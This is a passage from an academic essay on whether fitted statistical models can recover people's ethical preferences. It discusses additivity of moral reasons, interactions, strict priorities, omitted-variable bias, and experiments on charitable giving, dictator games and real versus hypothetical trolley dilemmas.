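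When a choice has to be made anyway, one can use minimax regret. For each option, the researcher calculates how much worse it could be than the best available option under the weights least favourable to it, then picks the option with the smallest such gap. Suppose someone must do either the harmful legal act or the harmless illegal one. Each could be 4 points worse than the other, so the rule gives no answer. If a third act is available that is average in both harm and illegality, it scores 0 whatever w is and can be at most 2 points worse than the best alternative, so minimax regret selects it.

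Hedging this way takes a moral position that the respondent never endorsed, even if it seems sensible. The compromise is never the best option by her own standards, unless w is exactly 1 and all three acts tie. The calculation also compares points across different sets of weights, which makes sense only if the points share a scale. Here they do, because the weights always add up to 2. A researcher who fixed the scale differently could get a different recommendation from the same answers.

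Researchers also have to choose how well a set of weights must fit to be kept. Breiman's illustration used a margin of 1% in squared error, and the UCLA guide used 0.005 in R². Neither figure has any special authority. A wide margin keeps so many sets of weights that they have very little in common, and a narrow one brings back the false precision the method was supposed to avoid. The researcher can at least publish the margin and show how the conclusions change as it widens, which is more informative than one set of weights printed to two decimal places.

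The most serious weakness is that the models can all agree and still be wrong, because they include only variables that somebody put on the list. If Over and Greenberg had kept every set of weights on their 15 principles that fitted a participant's ratings, none of the resulting models would have had a separate term for physical pain. Suppose an act causes severe pain to a tough, healthy adult who is not troubled by it afterwards, and benefits others enough to outweigh the pain. The models might all score this act as fairly harmless, but their agreement would not be evidence that the participant thinks so.

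## Whether moral considerations add up

A researcher with a complete list of considerations would still have to decide how they combine. The models described so far add them up, so each consideration contributes the same amount to the score regardless of the other facts of the case. If breaking a promise takes 2 points off an act that saves a life, it also takes 2 points off an act that saves nobody. Philosophers have argued about this assumption for decades, mostly without fitted models in mind.

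### Paired cases

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out what Rachels made of this, which comes to three steps:

1. Smith's act is no worse than Jones's, and the cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
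2. If a factor matters morally, then any two cases that differ only in that factor must differ in moral status.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

In *The additive fallacy*, Shelly Kagan (1988) objected that the second step assumes an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. In a sum, changing one factor always changes the total by the same amount, so a single pair of morally equal cases that differ only in that factor would prove that it has no effect. Kagan argued that someone could describe another pair, also differing only in killing and letting die, where the killing seems far worse. The same reasoning would then prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it isn't. He also asked why the factors should be added, when they might be multiplied or combined in some other way.

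In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill argues that such conflicting pairs show that at least one of the two intuitions is mistaken. That follows only if killing makes the same difference in every case. If its importance depends on the circumstances, both intuitions can be right about their own cases. Kagan's objection means that anyone who relies on addition has to defend it, though it doesn't prove that moral considerations fail to add up.

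Fitted weights rely on the same kind of comparison, averaged over many cases. Suppose a respondent rates how wrong it is to cause or allow a death, with and without malice:

| | Killing | Letting die |
|---|---|---|
| With malice | 10 | 10 |
| Without malice | 8 | 3 |

For this respondent, killing adds 5 points in cases without malice and 0 in cases with it. An additive model gives killing the same weight in every case. That weight is 2.5 if half the cases in the study involve malice, 0.5 if nine in ten do, and 4.5 if one in ten do. All three weights are wrong for every case she rated.

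### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons is a broader challenge. It holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one context may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. In *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, Tsu gives the example of lying. The fact that a statement is a lie is normally a reason against making it, but in a bluffing game it can be a reason in favour. Dancy calls the game an enabler, a condition that lets a feature count as a reason without being part of that reason. Cullity and Holton discuss the best-known example, enjoyment. That someone would enjoy an activity is usually a reason to help them do it, but according to holists the enjoyment of cruelty counts against an act.

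Reversals like these are harder for an additive model to handle than the multiplication Kagan suggests. If wrongness is harm multiplied by responsibility, and both are positive, then its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the researcher can fit weights to those. No such rescaling can help with lying, because if a lie makes an act worse outside a game and better inside one, it will still do so on any scale that keeps the acts in the same order.

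This threatens the method less if the reversals follow a pattern. Piller (2006), in *Particularism and the structure of reasons*, accepts holism but calls it uninteresting, because he thinks deeper principles explain when a feature becomes a reason. If he is right, a fitted model might recover those principles. At the other extreme, *Turning on Default Reasons* quotes Margaret Little's claim that any feature may matter in some case, even the colour of a shoelace. If Little means that these features matter in ways no principle could capture, no finite list of variables and conditions would be enough.

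### Finer variables

An additive theorist can reply that the researcher chose the wrong variable. Perhaps enjoyment was never the reason, and innocent enjoyment was.

Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* gives a case where this reply works well. A bomb goes off if exactly one of two villains reaches his switch. Let each villain's variable be 1 if he reaches it and −1 if he doesn't, with weights a and b, and suppose that we ought to panic when the weighted sum is at least 0. If both or neither reach their switches, panicking would be a mistake, so a + b and −a − b must both be negative. But these add up to 0, and two negative numbers can't, so no weights will work. If the variable is instead whether the bomb will go off, one weight is enough, and surely the explosion is what gives us reason to panic.

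Keeling accepts that this is a reasonable answer but raises a different objection. With the cut-off fixed at 0, an additive model can represent decisions that require both of two reasons, or decisions where either reason is enough, but not both kinds. This is less of a problem for statisticians than for philosophers, because a fitted model can usually include a constant that moves the cut-off, though the constant doesn't help with the villains.

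Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows how far redefinition can go. One of his examples is a view inspired by Kant, that happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Suppose someone assigns these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4 | 1 |
| Vicious | −2 | 0 |

Happiness adds 3 points in the first row and takes away 2 in the second, so no single weight for happiness fits. Now replace virtue and happiness with four other facts, and give each a value:

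- the person is not both vicious and happy: 3
- the person is not both vicious and unhappy: 1
- the person is not both virtuous and unhappy: 0
- the person is not both virtuous and happy: −3

The first three facts are true of a virtuous, happy person, so the total value is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The last three are true of a vicious, happy person, so the total is 1 + 0 − 3 = −2. The sums also give the right values in the other two cases. Brown argues that almost any set of values for whole situations has an additive counterpart of this kind, and that additivity therefore matters only when some of the parts could exist on their own, as a bicycle pedal can.

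This redefinition keeps the model additive but removes most of what additivity claims. An additive model with one weight for virtue and one for happiness could predict the fourth value in the table from the other three, and its prediction would be wrong. The redefined model uses four numbers to describe four cases, so it would have fitted any values and can't predict a case the researcher hasn't already seen. A single finer variable, such as innocent enjoyment, needs far fewer numbers. But somebody has to decide which enjoyments are innocent, and that is a moral judgement of the kind the weights were supposed to reveal.

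### Interactions and switches

Statisticians usually keep the original variables and add interaction terms, which are products of two or more of them. Some participants in the self-driving car study by Gros and colleagues thought that a victim's responsibility mattered less if the victim was a child. A model could represent this as

score for hitting the victim = 1.0 × responsible − 0.7 × responsible × child

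where each variable is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. Responsibility then makes hitting an adult more acceptable by 1 point and hitting a child more acceptable by only 0.3.

One interaction is easy to estimate, but a researcher who doesn't know which ones matter has to consider them all. Over and Greenberg ended up with fifteen considerations, which have 105 pairwise interactions (15 × 14 / 2). Adding these to the original 15 makes 120 weights, but each participant gave only about 130 ratings. Dawes's rule of thumb of at least 15 observations per variable would require 1,800. There are also 455 interactions among three considerations, and so on up to all fifteen. If each consideration is simply present or absent, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations, and Over and Greenberg's 323 scenarios could cover at most 1% of them. A model with every interaction has one weight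 for each combination, counting the constant, so it can fit any judgements, as Brown's redefined parts can.

Researchers can reduce the number of interactions they have to estimate by assuming that most are zero, or that people share them. These assumptions are often sensible, and they are easy to test for any particular pair of considerations, though the researcher has to suspect that pair first. In principle, four cases are enough to show whether changing one consideration makes the same difference with and without the other.

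A condition that cancels a reason also needs an interaction term. If lying is unobjectionable in a game, the model can multiply the weight on lying by 0 whenever there is a game, or it can use the finer variable "lie told outside a game". Dancy insists that the absence of a game is not part of the reason against lying. Because both versions of the model give every case the same score, no record of a respondent's judgements could show whether she agrees with him.

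### Strict priorities and thresholds

Some people don't trade considerations off against each other. A person with a strict priority compares two options on the most important consideration, and looks at the next one only if the options tie. Others have a threshold, and will set a prohibition aside once enough is at stake.

The philosopher Warren Quinn defended roughly this sort of priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that rights against being harmed take precedence over rights to be helped. Quinn argued that if others may kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, he has no real say over his own body, because what may be done to it depends only on how the gains and losses compare. This is a reason to give harming someone more weight than failing to help, but it doesn't establish whether the extra weight should be infinite or whether some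 number of lives would outweigh it.

A sample of choices often can't tell us either. Suppose a respondent always chooses the outcome with fewer deaths, and considers injuries only when the deaths are equal. If no outcome in the study has more than nine injuries, this score reproduces all her choices:

badness = 10 × deaths + 1 × injuries

One death scores 10 and one injury scores 1, so with at most nine injuries, deaths decide before injuries do, just as tens decide before units in two-digit numbers. But eleven injuries score 11, so the model will choose the death instead. If the weight on a death is raised to 1,000, the same failure occurs at 1,001 injuries. Another respondent, who would accept a death to prevent 500 injuries, would have given the same answers in the study.

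The logit model has a further problem with respondents who never deviate from such a rule. Larger weights always make their recorded answers slightly more probable, so there is no best finite estimate. The software either stops searching at some point or penalises large weights, and the weights it reports depend on the stopping point or the penalty.

Addition itself can survive here if the researcher transforms the number of injuries. With n injuries, n/(n + 1) is always less than 1, so a score of deaths + n/(n + 1) respects the priority however many people are injured. It fits the study's choices no better than the score with a weight of 10, and the two disagree about every large accident in which many injuries could be avoided at the cost of one death. Only questions with much larger numbers could separate them. (If both harms vary continuously, as with a risk of death and a risk of injury,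 no numerical score can represent a strict priority. Each level of the first risk would need its own interval of scores, and the number line doesn't have room for that many separate intervals.)

### What a good linear fit shows

Even if moral judgement is full of reversals and thresholds, additive models often predict it quite well, because the exceptions are rare in the sample. Suppose a respondent rates a lie at −1 in ordinary life, +1 in a bluffing game, and everything else at 0. If half the acts are lies and one act in 100 takes place in a game, an additive model explains 96% of the variation in her ratings. But it predicts that, within a game, lying lowers her rating by 0.98, when it actually raises it by 1.

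Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, explained why even a model that fits a judge's ratings perfectly wouldn't reveal how the judge reasons. For positive numbers, X + Y always equals √(X² + 2XY + Y²), so the ratings can't show which of the two calculations the judge carried out, if either. Hoffman borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, and a linear model is like the formula in that it describes some properties accurately but leaves out others.

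Hoffman had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then divide 100 points among the nine according to how much each had mattered. The linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.948 with the first judge's ratings and 0.829 with the second's. Yet the second judge's points closely matched the fitted weights, while the first judge's differed noticeably on three of the nine, even though the model predicted the first judge's ratings about as well as anything could, given how much they varied on a second attempt.

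Hoffman also studied a counselling psychologist, D, who rated how sociable people were from eight personality scores. D said in an interview that he looked for an overall pattern. He treated a score as high only if it was at least one standard deviation above average, and some scores mattered to him only in pairs, when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model with these features, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings. An ordinary linear model reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

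That may be true of D, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Hoffman tested only one translation of D's description into algebra, in which four of the eight scores appeared only in products. A poor translation could fit worse than a linear model even if D had described himself accurately. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of clinicians' judgements of mental disorder, attributes earlier failures to find nonlinearity to a lack of good nonlinear models. Its own models took account of how widely the scores varied within a patient's profile and fitted the judgements better than the linear model did.

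### Learning weights that depend on context

Recent work in machine ethics models the weight of a reason as dependent on context. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) give each reason a default weight that other considerations can change. An amplifier increases the weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter sets it to zero.

In their example, you can eat a piece of cake or give it to your niece. You promised your mother that you would eat it (2 points for eating), and you would enjoy it (2). Your niece is hungry (3 points for giving) and would enjoy it too (2), but she stole a toy earlier today (3 points against giving). Eating wins by 4 to 2. Then you learn two more facts. Your niece regrets the theft, which reduces the points against giving from 3 to 1, and your mother releases you from the promise, which removes its 2 points.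 Giving now wins by 4 to 2. Either fact alone would have produced a tie.

Alcaraz and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to learn the weights. It starts with ten candidate sets of weights and counts how many training cases each gets right. It then keeps the more successful sets, combines parts of them, changes some weights at random, and repeats this for 100 rounds. With 200 training cases and 50 considerations, the learned weights gave the right answer in about 90% of new cases. With 100 considerations, accuracy was still above 80%.

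These results come from artificial cases, which a computer generated from weights that Alcaraz and colleagues had set, so there was always a correct answer to find. Alcaraz and colleagues also gave the algorithm the structure, meaning which considerations are reasons and which modify others. For human judgements, the structure is a large part of what we don't know. Among 15 considerations, there are 210 possible pairs of a modifier and the consideration it modifies (15 × 14), and each modifier could amplify, attenuate or undercut.

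They also tested whether it matters how modifiers combine with default weights. They generated cases using four rules (one additive, one multiplicative and two mixed) and had the algorithm learn each set of cases under each rule. The table gives the percentage of new cases it got right.

| Rule used for learning | Additive cases | Multiplicative cases | First mixed cases | Second mixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
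| Additive | 90.3 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 94.9 |
| Multiplicative | 93.3 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| First mixed | 92.7 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Second mixed | 93.0 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 94.6 |

In every column, the rule that had generated the cases did worst. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the rules are probably about equally good. Alcaraz and colleagues welcome the finding that the choice between most of the rules hardly matters, and it is good news for someone building a machine that has to give acceptable answers. But someone who wants to know how a person's reasons combine faces Hoffman's problem again, because accuracy on new cases could not be used to tell which of the four candidate rules was the right one.

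## Ethical preference mixed with other motives

A researcher could list every moral consideration, combine them correctly, and still misinterpret people's behaviour, because different motives can produce the same act. Someone may give money to a collector because she thinks she ought to, because she wants to look generous, or because she finds it hard to refuse in person. If the researcher measures only the moral considerations, the weights fitted to them will include the effects of any other motives that tend to be present in the same cases.

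### What a missing cause does to a weight

Suppose that donations depend on how badly the recipients need money and on how much pressure the donor feels. Each unit of need adds 1 dollar and each unit of pressure adds 2:

donation = 1 × need + 2 × pressure

The researcher has measured need but not pressure. Needier causes also send more insistent collectors, so pressure rises by 0.5 on average for each extra unit of need. This 0.5 is the slope of pressure on need. When need rises by one unit, donations rise by 1 dollar because of the need and by another 2 × 0.5 = 1 dollar because of the pressure that comes with it. A regression on need alone credits the whole rise to need:

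estimated weight = true weight + weight of missing cause × its slope on the variable

= 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2

Econometricians call this error omitted-variable bias and the situation that produces it confounding. The same formula explains why dropping illegality from the model of harmful acts raised the weight on harm from 1 to 1.95. But unlike illegality, pressure may not be a moral consideration.

More donations of the same kind won't correct the estimate. Bias can also run the other way. If the neediest causes had the most timid collectors, with a slope of −0.5, the estimate would be 1 − 1 = 0, and donors would appear not to care about need at all. (The formula is exact for least squares and only approximate for the logit model. There, a missing cause that is unrelated to need still adds noise, which shrinks all the weights.)

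Varying need independently removes this bias, unless need itself creates the pressure. Refusing a starving family looks worse than refusing an opera house, so a respondent who worries about how she looks will feel more pressure to help the family under any design. To separate that worry from her ethical preference, a study has to vary the pressure while holding need constant.

### Fundraisers at the door

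DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, did this with a door-to-door campaign. Between April and October 2008, their solicitors approached 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, collecting either for a well-regarded local children's hospital or for an out-of-state charity that most residents didn't know. The AEA RCT Registry entry for the experiment, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, lists 3,166 households that had no warning, 3,432 that found a flyer on the doorknob a day ahead giving the hour of the visit, and 1,070 that received a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

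We would expect people who enjoy giving to try to be at home for the visit or to send the money another way, and people who give only because someone is standing in front of them to avoid the visit. The approximate figures below follow from the percentage changes that DellaVigna and colleagues report.

| | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | about 37% | about 32% |
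| Gave to the hospital | 7% | no fall | about 5% |
| Gave to the out-of-state charity | 5% | no fall | about 3% |

Almost all of the lost donations were of $10 or less. Only one household in the whole experiment gave by mail or online.

To estimate social pressure in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a model in which a donor's utility is the value of the money she keeps, plus her altruism towards the charity, minus a penalty for giving little or nothing while the solicitor is present. The penalty is largest if she gives nothing, shrinks as the gift grows, and disappears if she isn't at home. People are therefore more likely to answer the door if they are altruistic, and less likely if they are sensitive to pressure. The model also requires an estimate of how readily people change their plans for money, so the researchers asked a further 11,900 households to complete a survey and varied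 the payment between nothing, $5 and $10.

They estimate that refusing in person was as bad for people as losing $3.75 when the money was for the hospital and $1.44 when it was for the other charity. About three quarters of the people approached had no altruism towards either. Half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter. The average visit left a household worse off by the equivalent of $1.10 when the money was for the hospital and $0.44 when it was for the other charity.

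The pressure was greater for the hospital, the charity people liked better, which is what the positive slope in the formula represents. Anyone who inferred each charity's value from donations alone would mistake some of this extra pressure for extra regard for the hospital. The bias doesn't seem to have changed the order, since the hospital kept its lead of about two percentage points when people could opt out.

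The flyer might have made the charities look second-rate, but DellaVigna and colleagues point out that this doesn't readily explain why only small donations fell. They also caution that they studied an extra request at the door, and that people may have better motives for the rest of their giving. A larger difficulty in identifying ethical preferences is that "altruism" in this model includes the pleasure and prestige of giving, which the experiment wasn't designed to separate.

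The model may also remove too much. Suppose a woman believes she has a duty to help people who ask her directly, but no duty to wait at home for them to ask. She will give if a solicitor surprises her and may well tick the box if she can. She behaves like someone who gives under pressure, so the model will count her principle as part of the $3.75.

### Not wanting to know

People can also put pressure on themselves. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) studied this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* with a dictator game, in which one player decides what both receive. Marginal Revolution's blog post about the paper, *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), describes one version in which the player can either take $6 and leave $1 for the other person or take $5 and leave $5. Most people choose the equal split.

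One explanation is that they care about what the other person gets. Let w be the value a player puts on a dollar for the other person, compared with a dollar for herself. She prefers the equal split if

5 + 5w > 6 + w

which is true when w is greater than 1/4. Now suppose that she can't see the other person's payoffs, and that they are equally likely to be the other way round, so that her $6 comes with $5 for the other person and her $5 comes with $1. She can find out by clicking a button, at no cost. If w is 0.5 and she takes the $6 without looking, the outcome is worth 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 to her on average. If she looks, she can choose the equal split when it is available (7.5) and take the $6 when that also gives the other person $5 (8.5), for an average of 8. Looking is better for every value of w above 1/4, so anyone who chose the equal split out of concern for the other person should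 click the button.

Many people don't behave this way. When Dana and colleagues let participants leave the connection between their choice and its result uncertain, participants were significantly less generous than when the connection was plain. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed that fair behaviour declines when people can ignore the consequences for others at the click of a button. Their experiment was double-blind, a design meant to stop even the experimenters from linking choices to people.

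Marginal Revolution describes another version in which two people choose at the same time, and the third person gets the bad deal only if both choose it. If the other chooser chooses generously, Alice's choice makes no difference. If he chooses selfishly, she faces the same two outcomes as before. So someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to change her answer, yet people are much more likely to choose selfishly in this version.

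Dana and colleagues conclude that many people are fair in the plain game mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. The double-blind result suggests that appearing unfair to oneself matters a good deal. If they are right, a weight fitted to the plain game overstates how much the players care about the other person's money. However, a player who dislikes seeing herself as unfair must have some idea of what is unfair. Her choice of the equal split is better evidence of the standard she accepts than of how much she wants the outcome that standard requires.

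### Choosing what one can justify

Economists have tried to model people who accept a moral standard but would rather get around it. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) gives each person a true preference, which she would act on if she never had to justify herself, and a set of justifiable preferences, which she thinks a good and reasonable person might have. She chooses the option she truly likes best among those that rank first under at least one justifiable preference.

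Ridout illustrates the model with an experiment that Snyder and others published in 1979. Participants chose between two rooms showing films, one of them empty and the other with a person in a wheelchair already there. They usually chose the empty room if the films were different, but not if the films were the same. Ridout imagines a participant who makes these choices:

- film 1 alone over film 2 alone
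- film 1 with the stranger over film 1 alone
- film 2 alone over film 1 with the stranger

These choices form a cycle. A fitted score gives each option a single number, so no set of weights can reproduce them, but the justification model can. In that model, the participant truly likes film 1 alone best, then film 2 alone, then film 1 with the stranger. She believes that any decent person would join the stranger if the films were the same, but that a decent person might prefer the other film if they differed. She can therefore avoid the stranger only when the films differ, because she then has an excuse.

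The three paired choices don't establish this by themselves, because they fit three different true preferences, including one in which she likes film 1 with the stranger best. A choice from all three options settles the matter. Suppose she picks film 2 alone. In Ridout's model, someone passes over an option she truly prefers only if she has discarded it as unjustifiable, and adding that option to any larger set that includes the same alternatives won't change her choice. If she truly preferred film 2 alone to film 1 alone, she must have discarded it when she chose film 1 alone from that pair. But adding film 2 alone to the two film 1 options does change her choice, so she must truly prefer film 1 alone to film 2 alone. The same reasoning shows that she prefers film 2 alone to film 1 with the stranger. Snyder's experiment offered only pairs, as most studies of moral dilemmas do.

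Ridout proves that choices typically determine a unique true preference in a version of the model where people maximise expected utility. The exception is a person with a single justifiable preference. She always follows it, and her true preference only breaks ties. Her choices are consistent, but a researcher can't tell from them whether she wants to do what she does or is reluctantly obeying a moral standard.

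A researcher who wants ethical preferences will be more interested in the set of justifiable preferences, but choices reveal less about these. A person's choices rule out a moral view only when it would have justified something she wanted but didn't take. Ridout's method recovers the largest set of views that the choices don't rule out. In the film example, this set includes both the view that a decent person would put up with film 2 to be alone and the view that a decent person wouldn't. The participant may endorse only one of these views as an impartial observer, and her choices don't show which.

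In another of Ridout's examples, a researcher could easily mistake an excuse for a principle. Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido had people earn money by answering test questions at randomly assigned rates of pay, then asked one member of each pair to divide the joint earnings. Those with low pay and few correct answers tended to favour an equal split. Those with high pay and many correct answers favoured dividing the money in proportion to earnings, and those with low pay but many correct answers favoured dividing it in proportion to correct answers. Each principle is respectable, but each also benefited the person who applied it. Weights fitted to their decisions would reflect both their views about fairness and the luck of their pay rate. Asking the same people to divide money that two strangers had earned would remove the temptation to choose whichever principle gave them more.

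Ridout also shows how to use a change in pressure. If the stranger can watch our participant choose, and she now picks film 1 with the stranger from the full set, the model predicts that she will also pick that option over film 2 alone. More generally, the set of usable excuses should only shrink as the pressure rises, which a researcher can test. But the method assumes that people make each decision in isolation. Someone who has just relied on one excuse may feel obliged to stick to it, so a session of 13 dilemmas in a row, as on the Moral Machine, doesn't provide the right data.

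### Hypothetical and real choices

Hypothetical dilemmas avoid some of these problems, since respondents have no money to lose and no solicitor to face. Critics worry that the answers may poorly predict what the same people would do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* by confronting 192 students with what looked like a real dilemma. Each student saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse, both wired to an electroshock machine. In 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

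In the real version, 16% of the students did not press the button, compared with 34% in the written version. All the students had also rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one victim for several in ten hypothetical dilemmas. Each extra point on that scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the written version and by 1.35 in the real one, though the second effect was not statistically significant.

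Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour, but their numbers are less decisive. The test statistic they report implies a 95% confidence interval for the second figure of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to critics that the experiment had at least a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the hypothetical one, but that figure is hard to reconcile with such a wide interval.

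Bostyn's group later ran a larger experiment with people in place of the mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two people would receive real, painful shocks or a third person would receive one instead. Hypothetical answers "moderately predict" the real choices, according to the study's abstract. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection only very modest. By either description, hypothetical answers predicted behaviour better than they did in the mouse experiment.

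When participants faced the same choice a second time, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain. Bostyn reports that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. A model that weighted only the number of people shocked would treat the switching as noise, but many participants had a moral reason for it. Others said that the pair at least had each other, or that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim.

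Hypothetical answers may measure ethical preferences better than real choices do. Harsanyi's impartial observer is herself imaginary, and a person who calmly imagines a case may come closer to the observer's position than a student who has 20 seconds to act while an experimenter stands in the background. But it is easy to give a flattering answer to a hypothetical question, and Bostyn and colleagues suggest that hypothetical answers may owe more to virtue signalling than real choices do.

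The students in the mouse study also answered different kinds of questions. They judged what was appropriate in the ten dilemmas, but said what they would do in the written mouse dilemma. Someone can think it right to press the button and still expect to freeze. In the real experiment, the students' moral views were still related to how they felt about their decision. Those who approved more of sacrificing one for several had fewer doubts about it and felt less uncomfortable making it.

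### Belief and value

The students' choices also depended on what they thought would happen. Suppose a lifeboat crew can attempt a difficult rescue. One member values its success at 50 and puts the chance of success at 0.2. Another values it at 20 and puts the chance at 0.5. The expected value is the same for both:

0.2 × 50 = 0.5 × 20 = 10

Both will attempt the rescue if the alternative is guaranteed to achieve something worth 8, and neither will if it is worth 12. No number of choices between this rescue and guaranteed alternatives can distinguish the two people, because their choices depend only on the product of probability and value.

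The difference matters once the facts change. If the wind drops and everyone agrees that the chance is now 0.5, the rescue is worth 25 to the first person and still 10 to the second, so they will disagree about whether to give up a certain 15 for it. A researcher who had fitted weights to their earlier choices and reported identical values could not explain this disagreement.

The door-to-door experiment has this ambiguity too. DellaVigna and colleagues note that their altruism parameter can also capture what a donor believes about the charity's quality. Someone with a low estimated altruism parameter may be indifferent to sick children, or may think the hospital wastes money.

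One solution is to tell people the probabilities, but this fixes their beliefs only if they believe what they are told. In the mouse study, the students said afterwards that they had been 55% certain, on average, that no shocks would follow. If a typical student gave the shocks a 45% chance, her doubt reduced the expected harm to the five mice and to the single mouse by the same proportion, so five shocks still counted for five times as much as one. But it more than halved the weight of the harm relative to anything she was sure of, such as her own distress at pressing the button.

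The other solution is to measure beliefs separately. A researcher could offer the crew member a choice between a prize if the rescue succeeds and the same prize with a stated probability, then adjust that probability until she has no preference. If she settles at 0.2, she believes the rescue has a 0.2 probability of success, provided she values the prize equally whether or not it succeeds. Dividing 10 by 0.2 then gives her value of 50.

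Even when the odds are known, people's choices can mix ethical preferences with other motives. In a 2016 experiment that Ridout discusses, Exley had people choose between money for themselves and donations to charity, where one or the other could depend on chance. People treated risk as a reason against choosing a donation but as a reason for choosing their own payment, which no single attitude to risk can explain. According to Ridout, risk made it easier to turn down a donation without feeling selfish.

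### What controlled games can recover

Economic games offer the best prospect of separating motives by design. Researchers can fix the payoffs, keep the players anonymous and rule out any future dealings between them. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, start from a weakness in the most common game, where a player divides a fixed sum. Suppose she has $10 and gives away x, up to half. Let v be her weight on the other person's money and b her dislike of being ahead, with a weight of 1 on her own money:

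utility = (10 − x) + v × x − b × (10 − 2x)

Each dollar she gives changes this by −1 + v + 2b. A generous player with v = 0.6 and b = 0 will therefore always make the same choices as a player who dislikes inequality, with v = 0 and b = 0.3, so no amount of data from this game can distinguish them.

Changing the payoffs solves this. If a player chooses between $4 and $2 for herself, and the other person gets $2 either way, v drops out and any reluctance to take the $4 must come from b. Stanley and colleagues drew every payoff at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games, and compared 526 formulas for how players might value the results. In simulations, their method recovered preset preferences. They also had participants predict each other's choices, because choices depend on both what people want and what they expect others to do.

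They found that most people put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. Participants also disliked being ahead more than being behind, although they expected other participants to dislike being behind more. Sceptics about fitted weights often say such findings are impossible. The games use real choices to separate motives that look identical when someone divides a fixed sum.

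The estimates depend on the assumption that players care only about who ends up with what. Stanley and colleagues set aside reputation, self-image and social norms, and a simulation can't test the assumption because simulated players have no self-image to protect. In the game that Marginal Revolution describes, a player without other motives would need to put a weight of a quarter on the other person's money to choose the equal split, and one ninth is well below that. A dislike of being ahead could make up the difference, but so could not wanting to feel unfair.

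*Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* describes several experiments in which the assumption fails. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Players are more likely to reject a split of 8 and 2 if the proposer could have offered 5 and 5 than if the only alternative was 10 and 0. The money at stake in accepting or rejecting is the same in both cases. Some people who give when they have to play a dictator game would rather not play if given the option.

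The paper's explanation is that people have a stable preference for doing what they personally think is right, and that what they think is right depends on the situation. Some good evidence supports this. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found that people's willingness to follow rules in a task unrelated to sharing predicted how much they gave in a dictator game. Schram and Charness found that advice about what others considered appropriate made dictators more generous only when their choices were public, which suggests that something other than public opinion guides private giving.

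If this is correct, the paper's formula for decisions about money comes close to separating subjective from ethical preferences, because it gives a separate weight to the chooser's own view of what is right. But the researcher first has to find out what that view is. Krupka and Weber measured what people believed others would approve of by paying participants for matching the most common answer. A person's own moral view has no such answer to check against, so the researcher has to rely on what the person reports. Her behaviour then shows only how much weight she gives to the principles she reported. Asking may also change the behaviour. Capraro and colleagues found that people who had just stated what they thought was morally right went on to give more.

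## Separating values from the way people decide

A person who wants to do the right thing may still fail because she freezes, misjudges the odds, or overlooks a fact she would have cared about. Her behaviour depends on both her values and her decision process, which turns her values and beliefs into actions. Weights fitted to her behaviour reflect both. Anyone who treats the weights as her values is therefore making an assumption, perhaps without noticing, about which parts of her behaviour were mistakes.

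### One weight, two readings

Suppose a respondent answers questions about an emergency. If she does nothing, several people will die. If she presses a button, they will live but one other person will die. A researcher fits a logit model to her answers and gets this score for pressing, with doing nothing set at 0:

score = 0.8 × net lives saved − 1.6

She presses 50% of the time when pressing saves a net two lives, and 31% of the time when it saves a net one.

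The −1.6 may be a value. Many people think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and to her the difference may be worth two lives. But it may also be a bias towards inaction. She may care only about the number of lives but find acting so hard that it changes her choices as much as subtracting 1.6 points would. It may also be a mixture, such as a value of −1.0 and a bias of −0.6, or a value of −2.6 and a bias of +1.0 towards pressing buttons. Any two numbers that add up to −1.6 give the same probability for every question, so we cannot tell from her answers which account is right.

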